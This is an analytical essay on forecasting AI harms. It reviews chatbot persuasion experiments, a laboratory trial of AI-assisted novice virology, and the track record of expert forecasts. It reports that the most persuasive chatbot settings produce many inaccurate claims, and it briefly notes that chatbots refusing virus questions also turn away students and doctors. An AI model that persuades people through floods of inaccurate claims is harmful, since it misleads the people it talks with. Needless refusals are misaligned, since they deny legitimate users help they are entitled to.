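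The reply-picking method used a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the person's opinion. It raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models. The researchers suspect that those models produce more consistent replies, so picking among them makes less difference.

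Personalisation barely helped, even though many warnings about AI persuasion depend on it. Its effect did not exceed 1 point with any method. Coppock and colleagues similarly found that different kinds of voters respond to ads in much the same way.

Most of what made the chatbots more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims, and many of the extra claims were false. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was released over two years earlier. The false claims don't seem to be why the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

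The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The estimate is based on the methods of early 2025, and later post-training could raise it.

### Have newer models gone further?

Since these experiments began, AI models have improved far more in general ability than in persuasion. Chen and colleagues cite figures from the research group Epoch AI for June 2024 to December 2025, when the best scores rose from 54% to 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 1% to 41% on a set of research-level mathematics problems.

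Their own two experiments, in August and November 2025, used successive models from three companies. The raw results aren't comparable because the chatbots argued one side of each issue to everybody in August, but argued against whatever each participant already believed in November. However, xAI's Grok 4 was used in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough baseline.

In August, the other three companies' models beat Grok 4 by an average of 1.2 points on the minimum wage and 2.0 points on tuition. Three months later, their successors beat it by 4.2 and 4.8 points. This suggests a gain of about 3 points from one generation to the next, but the sampling error on the minimum-wage figure is about 4 points either way, so the true gain could be zero. Google's August model was also one of its lighter ones, which may exaggerate the improvement.

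Another way to judge progress is to compare chatbots with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for changing minds. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm shifted it by 6.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI average. Sam Altman's 2023 forecast of superhuman persuasion has therefore largely come true, at least for text conversations between strangers.

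The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the AI's result by 4.2 points.

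This points to a limit in how fast people read, which a faster model can't change. In these experiments, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims again, to more than 110, might add another 4 points or so. But people were already receiving about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute conversation. Reading that many words takes about eight minutes at an ordinary speed of around 240 words a minute, and they also had to write their own replies.

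Chatbots may have ways to persuade other than making more claims, however. Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling newer models to concentrate on information. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, tended to shift opinion more than others, although the researchers had not assigned that tactic at random. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the information-heavy strategy did best at changing opinions and worst at getting signatures. A limit on how far chatbots can shift opinion by adding claims would therefore not necessarily limit their effect on what people do.

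The effects on opinion also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had talked to AI, debaters or canvassers five to ten months earlier. Among those who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Kalla and Broockman also saw early persuasion decay in human campaigns. Repeated conversations might make the change last, but these experiments did not test that.

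The immediate effect of a conversation probably grew over 2025, by at most a few points per generation. There is much less sign that more people are having such conversations or that the effects last longer. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it, so a more eloquent chatbot would not have reached them.

### The laboratory trial is already out of date

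Hong and colleagues ran their trial of novices from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 only from 18 August, four days before the end, so most of the work relied on models from the first half of 2025. By December 2026, those models were well over a year older than the ones a novice could use.

METR measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete by themselves half the time, judged by how long the task takes a human professional. It estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, it would have grown more than fivefold between the start of the trial and December 2026. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so this trend is not a reason to expect a fivefold improvement in laboratory work.

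A better guide to whether the effect will grow is which of the novices' problems a more capable model could solve. Five of the 42 people who mastered cell culture without AI also completed cloning and virus production, compared with four of the 53 who mastered it with AI. Nearly all the room for improvement was therefore in the last two tasks, and mid-2025 models often gave people wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials for cloning.

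Suppose a newer model raised the chance of completing those two tasks from 12% to 50% for people who had mastered cell culture. If nothing else changed, 28% of novices would finish the whole sequence, about four times as many as did with the web alone. The 50% is invented, but the example shows how much one improvement could matter, even though AI made no difference in the trial.

Newer models should make fewer sequence errors, because the work consists of comparing and editing text. Hong and colleagues say that Biomni Lab, a specialised system, makes significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. Choosing materials from a list also depends mostly on knowledge, and neither task requires manual skill.

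Some parts of the work depend on manual skill. The trial's first task was measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and so few people met the standard at first that the researchers added an easier one on the second day to let them move on. Better written instructions would be of only limited help with that. But the novices' unexpected success at cell culture suggests that manual skill may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

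Hong and colleagues suggest several changes that might help novices more than the chatbots in their study did, including better training. Participants' total use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Heavier use had no detectable benefit, which could mean that practice doesn't matter or that hardly anyone practiced enough to become skilled. Participants also couldn't study the tasks outside the laboratory, which a determined novice would surely do.

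Zhang and colleagues found a gap between how models perform alone and how novices perform when using them, which makes training look more promising. Closing that gap would raise performance without a new model, but the study did not test a way to close it.

Visual guidance is another possibility, given how much participants valued YouTube. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees, could teach skills that are hard to learn from text. An assistant that watched a novice work and pointed out mistakes would help in a way that better answers to typed questions do not.

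Laboratory automation could remove the need for manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. But a novice would then need access to the equipment, and its owner could check what people asked it to make.

### How a flat effect could suddenly jump

Steady improvement in an AI can produce a sudden change in results. Suppose an AI agent must complete all 20 steps of a task without help, and its chance of success is the same at each step. The product model then gives the following results.

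| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who counted only completed tasks would see almost no effect from the first agent and a large effect by the last, while one who recorded progress at each step would see gradual improvement throughout. Real agents can often correct mistakes, which would make the rise come earlier, but the pattern holds for any long chain of steps. This is a good reason to take seriously the small gains in the laboratory trial, where AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 stages but did not finish more often.

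Under the weakest-step model, effects could jump even more sharply. While a bottleneck remains, improvements to other steps have no visible effect, but they take effect once it is removed. An AI that excelled at every other part of a task would look useless until it, or some other tool, took over the blocking step.

Sometimes the user limits how well a model performs a task. If the model works better alone than with a novice in charge, giving it the whole task could raise performance at once. AI-enabled intrusion may be an early case, since by 2026 agents were running sequences of commands that hackers had previously managed themselves. The available counts are not enough to establish that damage jumped as a result.

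A product change can also remove a bottleneck. Velez and colleagues changed their service's home page and news digest, while the model had not improved. They estimate that without those changes, reaching as many people with the hidden arguments would have taken 11 more weeks.

### What would show that a jump is coming

The most direct test would be to repeat the laboratory trial with the suspected bottleneck removed, by giving half the participants correct sequences and a correct list of materials for the same harmless virus. If many more of them finished than in the other half, a model that reliably supplied the same information should have a similar effect. If they still failed, better models would probably have little effect until something else changed.

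Persuasion researchers have, in effect, already tested this by paying people to talk to a chatbot. Their results give good reason to expect a much larger immediate effect on public opinion if people began voluntarily discussing politics with persuasive chatbots. How often people do so is more important to track than how persuasive each new model is.

In biology, warning signs would include novices failing at later steps than before, or models completing the planning and sequence work without errors that an expert must correct. A rising score on a written test would be much weaker evidence, because models already scored impressively before the 2025 trial.

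Without signs like these, people can explain away any result by saying "it is early". If a trial finds nothing, they can say that the next model will be different, and say the same about the one after that. The claim becomes testable only when somebody attaches a date or a capability to it. For example, a biologist could predict that once models stop making sequence errors, at least 20% of novices in a repeat of the trial will finish. If the errors disappeared and still only 7% finished, the prediction would have failed.

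People who believe in a lasting limit should also say what results would count against it, because the claim that people are hard to persuade is consistent with almost any result. The 2024 study of single messages came close to doing this by estimating a ceiling of about 12 points for models not specially trained to persuade. If messages from several such models reliably exceeded that figure on the same issues, that would be evidence against the ceiling.

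### Could slow adoption keep the effects small?

Even a large jump in AI ability might take a long time to matter. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products from it, and getting people and organisations to use them. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change, however fast research advances. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, caution slows adoption further.

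Slow adoption explains why AI can score well on tests and still have small effects on the world. It also gives society time to respond, because a capability that takes ten years to spread is easier to regulate than one that arrives everywhere at once. This explanation fits political persuasion fairly well, since a chatbot can't sway a nation until a large part of the population talks to it about politics.

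The best reply to the slow-diffusion argument is that it describes most users, while harm often depends on the fastest adopters. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and worry about lawsuits, but a criminal can start using a model on the day of its release and can tolerate it failing nine times out of ten. Political campaigns have also adopted AI quickly, as their spending on AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms showed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters.

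Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that adopting a tool is different from succeeding with it. An attacker who adopts AI quickly still has to get past email filters, banks' fraud checks or a supplier's controls on materials. That is a fair answer where such defences exist, but by their own argument, the organisations that run them are likely to adopt new technology slowly. If attackers start using AI to find security flaws within days and a government agency takes a year to improve its defences, the agency's slow adoption makes the harm worse.

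## What the record implies for forecasting

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI systems would soon be able to do and to overestimate how much those abilities would affect people. Simply becoming more or less worried about AI would correct one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

### Effects below the forecasts, capabilities above them

Before anyone knew the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually on many subjects) to predict them. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of novices who would finish the core sequence. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

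| | Web only | With AI | AI ÷ web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of both completion rates, yet they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. They mainly overestimated novices, expecting nearly a third to finish with the web alone when about one in fifteen did. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

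People commonly overestimate effects outside AI too. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict the results of their studies. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found. Experts in the field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. *Politicizing mask-wearing* reports the same pattern for messages encouraging people to wear masks. The predictions of 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople correlated with the results, but every group's predictions were too high.

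People who work in political persuasion do not seem to be good even at ranking messages. Joshua Kalla, David Broockman and two colleagues measured the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues, then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that both groups did barely better than chance and that experienced professionals did no better than others. The strategists who thought AI ads looked effective during the 2026 midterms were making the same kind of judgement, so their opinion deserves little weight.

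Forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three sets of test questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters' scepticism seems to have made them less accurate on these questions, though it seems to have helped them with the laboratory trial.

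More recent forecasts have become outdated just as quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from that spring about the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

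*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Whether that proof counts depends on how a forecasting question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), where 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The proof doesn't settle that question because Alpöge worked with Claude.

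Both mistakes turned up in biology in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. It scored 43.8%, about twice the average for expert virologists, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Yet in the laboratory trial that summer, novices with access to o3 finished no more often than those without AI.

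The 2022 tournament contains another hint that forecasters are more likely to underestimate what a technology can do than how widely it will spread. They were too optimistic about technologies that have to be built at scale. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. For AI, "no change" is a sensible starting point for forecasting effects on people, and "the trend continues" is a sensible one for capabilities. But the Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. A forecaster can build an excellent record by always predicting no catastrophe,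 even though this approach would miss one that did occur.

### How much to discount a survey result

Forecasters can correct for the fact that predicted effects tend to be too large. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends pooling several people's forecasts, giving more weight to those with a good record, and moving the result towards a realistic benchmark. In the laboratory trial, the pooled forecast implied that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25. Moving that halfway to 1, which means no effect, gives about 1.6. The choice of halfway is arbitrary, but 1.6 is much closer to the 1.3 that Hong and colleagues later estimated by pooling all their tasks.

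Survey-based forecasts of persuasion need to be reduced further, because people pay more attention in a survey than at home. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of its survey effect an unskippable YouTube ad would have outside the survey. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. If an ad's effect in a survey is 5 percentage points after five weeks, the median implies a real effect of 0.7 points, and the range implies 0.05 to 3 points.

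Chen and colleagues chose the 1% because real campaigns usually have minimal effects and experts overrate persuasion. Those are good reasons to go below the median of the 12 guesses, but not to pick the lowest one. A forecast should show the whole range, since the choice between 1% and 60% changes the answer far more than any difference between ads. The range still reflects only 12 opinions, and a study that measured the same ads in both settings would be much better.

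A forecast about an electorate also has to include the people who never see the ad. If 30% of voters see it and it moves them by 0.7 points, overall opinion moves by about 0.2 points. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the effect straight after viewing was about 13 points, and a forecaster who used that figure for the whole electorate would be too high by a factor of 60.

### Updating on two small effects

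A forecaster also has to decide why an effect is small, because the reason affects what will happen next. Suppose someone first gives a 25% chance to each of four explanations: a real limit, a bottleneck, weak measurement and an early stage. A weak study then finds no statistically significant harm. Two years later, after models have improved greatly, a larger study still finds only a small effect. Both studies measure the harm itself, so a bottleneck would keep the measured effect small.

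After each result, the forecaster multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of that result if the explanation were true, then rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100%.

| All numbers invented | Limit | Bottleneck | Weak measurement | Early stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of a null result in the weak study | 90% | 90% | 65% | 90% |
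| Probability after the weak study | 27% | 27% | 19% | 27% |
| Chance that the effect stays small after models improve | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Probability after both results | 38% | 38% | 15% | 8% |

The weak study's null result does little to distinguish between the explanations. Under three of them, the effect is currently small, so a null result is expected. If the harm is already sizeable, the study still had a 65% chance of missing it, close to the laboratory trial's chance of missing a doubling of the odds.

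The later result is much more informative because the explanations imply different results. If AI is at an early stage, the harm should have grown. The odds favoring a limit over an early stage therefore move from even to 4.5 to 1, whereas the weak study never moved the odds between any two explanations beyond 1.4 to 1. Weak measurement also becomes a somewhat less likely explanation because the larger sample fixes one possible flaw, though it would not help if both studies measured the wrong thing.

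If a later study finds no effect even though the models have improved, that is good evidence of a limit only if the study could have detected a larger effect. If it had a 65% chance of missing one, as the first study did, its null result would favor a limit over an early stage by only 1.4 to 1.

Neither result distinguishes a limit from a bottleneck. If millions of people started asking chatbots for political advice and opinions still did not change, a limit would become much more likely than a bottleneck.

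Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a large effect within the next two years is 2% under a limit, 10% under a bottleneck, 30% under weak measurement and 50% at an early stage. Weighting each chance by the probability of its explanation gives a forecast of 23% at the start, 22% after the weak study and 13% after both results. Two-thirds of that final 13% comes from weak measurement and an early stage, which by then have less than a quarter of the probability between them. Treating the most likely explanation as certain would give a forecast of 2% or 10%, which is too low.

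### What to forecast under each explanation

If the effect has reached a real limit, the best forecast is that it will stay at its measured size. In that case, news that models have become better at mathematics or coding should not change the forecast.

When a bottleneck limits AI's effects, a forecast should focus on that bottleneck. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares driverless-car technology to a battery that is charging up but will discharge more slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with one regulation after another. He therefore forecasts that driverless cars will spread more slowly than progress in AI alone would suggest. Applying the same approach to persuasion would mean forecasting how many people discuss politics with chatbots.

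When measurement is weak, forecasts should span a wider range in both directions, since poor studies can exaggerate harm as well as miss it. The forecasts for a repeat of the laboratory trial look too narrow. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters gave a median of 7% for the share of AI users who would finish in a 2026 repeat, and half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. That spread reflects how closely the forecasters agreed rather than how precisely the result can be predicted. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance alone would put about a third of repeats with 77 AI users below 4% or above 10%.

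If AI is at an early stage, the forecast should specify a capability and a date. The forum post *AI and biological risk* specifies both. Its median estimate was that AI would be able to support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons by late 2025. But "support" could mean anything from explaining a term to rescuing a failed experiment, so two people could look at the laboratory trial and disagree about whether the forecast came true. People who bet on a forecast have to settle such details. In 2018 the researcher Tim Hwang, who doubted the danger from deepfakes, arranged a wager on whether a significant one would emerge by the end of that year, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024).

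### Forecasts for elections, persuasion and biology

For election deepfakes, it helps to forecast the amount of AI content separately from its effect. Spending on AI-made ads grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, and a forecaster can reasonably expect more in 2028, but that growth provides almost no evidence about how the ads affect votes. For a national race, a sensible starting point is to assume that an AI attack ad has about the same effect as the conventional ad it replaces. The range of estimates should be wider for primaries and local races, where there is less evidence.

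Forecasting that a deepfake will change some election is also very different from forecasting that one will change a particular election. Suppose a fake shifts the margin between two candidates by 0.2 points, one race in 100 is that close, and the fake favors the eventual winner in half of those. It would then decide one race in 200. If similar fakes appeared in 100 races, the chance that at least one result would change is about 39%, and in 500 races it is about 92%. These numbers are invented, but they show how Chesney and Citron's forecast that fakes would tip an outcome "sooner or later" could come true even if the average effect stayed tiny.

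For chatbots, the forecast shift in a vote is the share of voters reached multiplied by the effect that lasts until they vote. Suppose that in the month before a referendum in 2028, 10% of voters have a conversation in which a chatbot argues for one side. If the conversation moves them by 12 points and a third of that lasts, the result moves by 0.4 points. The 10% is a guess, and anything from 2% to 30% seems defensible, which would put the shift between 0.08 and 1.2 points. By comparison, a model 3 points more persuasive would raise the shift only from 0.4 to 0.5 points.

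In biology, a median forecast can leave out the most important possibility, a large jump in how many novices succeed with AI. The forecasters who saw the laboratory results gave a median of 11% for the completion rate with AI in a 2030 repeat, only modestly above the 7% for 2026. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that models will keep making the errors that blocked novices, leaving the rate at 7%, and a 30% chance that the errors will disappear and the rate will jump to 30%. This forecaster's median is 7%, the same as that of someone who expects no change, but the average is 14%. Asking both for the chance that more than a fifth of novices finish would distinguish their forecasts.

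### Average effects and rare catastrophes

The average effect of election ads on voters is close to what people care about, but an average effect is a poor guide to the risk of a deliberate epidemic, because a single capable attacker could be enough to cause one.

That is a good reason not to treat the laboratory trial as proof of safety, but it does not justify any particular probability of disaster. The trial can rule out neither a one-in-100 risk nor a one-in-20,000 risk. Before learning the results, the forecasters in the laboratory study estimated the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

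The trial changed these estimates a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable if novices' skill is only part of the risk, and the forecasters' other answers allow a rough estimate of how large a part they thought it was.

The forecasters estimated the outbreak risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI could finish the core sequence, 0.7% if 25% could, and 1.3% if 50% could. Suppose a share *s* of the 0.3% risk rises in proportion to novices' success while the rest stays the same. A fivefold rise in success then multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4*s*. Since 0.7 ÷ 0.3 is about 2.3, *s* is about one-third. The tenfold rise, from 5% to 50%, gives a similar share of 37%. The forecasters answered as if roughly a third of that risk depended on what novices can do. They may have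 had a smaller share in mind, because an AI that helped novices so much would presumably also help experts.

Forecasts of this kind are hard to check. In the earlier study of biosecurity experts, the median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. AI had done so by April 2025, but the forecasters in the later study still started at 0.3% rather than 1.5%. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, and they may have thought the test mattered less.

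Waiting for events would not settle the matter soon either. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. A decade without one would therefore favor the lower figure by only 1.13 to 1. Trusting the best short-term forecasters would not settle it, because in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

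A better approach is to separately estimate the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage. Most of these estimates will still be guesses, but others can dispute each one, and trials can replace some with measurements.

### Acting early and the cost of false alarms

The case for acting before the evidence is clear is that passing laws and building safeguards may take months or years. If a government waits to start until a laboratory trial finds a large effect, people will already be using the model while that work is done. The experts in the biosecurity study estimated that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the annual risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and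 orders.

For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent 850 deaths a year on average, but only if AI reaches that ability. If the chance of that were 10%, an invented figure, the expected benefit would be 85 deaths prevented a year, plus any that the precautions would prevent if AI were less capable. The precautions might still be worth the expense, but that depends heavily on a probability nobody has measured. That uncertainty favors precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse, or useful against attackers who don't use AI, such as screening orders.

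Hong and colleagues argue that biosecurity policy should adapt as researchers keep testing what people can do with AI in a laboratory, rather than rest on a fixed judgement about current models. To follow that advice, a government would have to say in advance which results would lead it to tighten a rule and which to relax one.

Acting on a danger that never arrives also does harm. A chatbot that refuses questions about viruses also refuses students and doctors. Warnings about elections may damage the public trust they are meant to protect. The Daily Beast's opinion piece from the summer of 2024 argues that alarm about deepfakes had done more harm to trust than deepfakes themselves. In one of its examples, some Republicans relied on a notoriously unreliable deepfake detector to claim that AI had generated a phone call Joe Biden made to Kamala Harris after he gave up his campaign for re-election.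 Another example is the war in Gaza, where deepfakes were uncommon early on but the idea that they were everywhere made people doubt genuine reporting.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The article cites a survey in which 72% of people worried daily about being fooled by deepfakes, but the survey doesn't show that warnings caused the worry. Some people may have been reacting to fakes they had seen. Critics who demand a comparison group before blaming deepfakes for lost trust should apply the same standard to the warnings. An experiment could show some people a typical news story about deepfakes and the election and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups whether they trust the vote count and whether a genuine video is real.

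Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to direct warnings at people who can act on them. If a warning to a supplier of synthetic DNA proves false, the supplier loses some money on extra checks. Election officials can prepare to debunk a fake call about polling places without anyone telling every voter that nothing on a screen is reliable. Such a message would give voters little to do except trust less.

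Putting a number on a warning would also make false alarms easier to recognize. Suppose an expert warns before each of five elections that a deepfake might change the result, and none does. If the risks were independent and the expert had put each at 10%, the chance of five elections without such an upset would be 59%. At 50% each, the chance would be 3%, and people would have good reason to stop trusting the expert's warnings.
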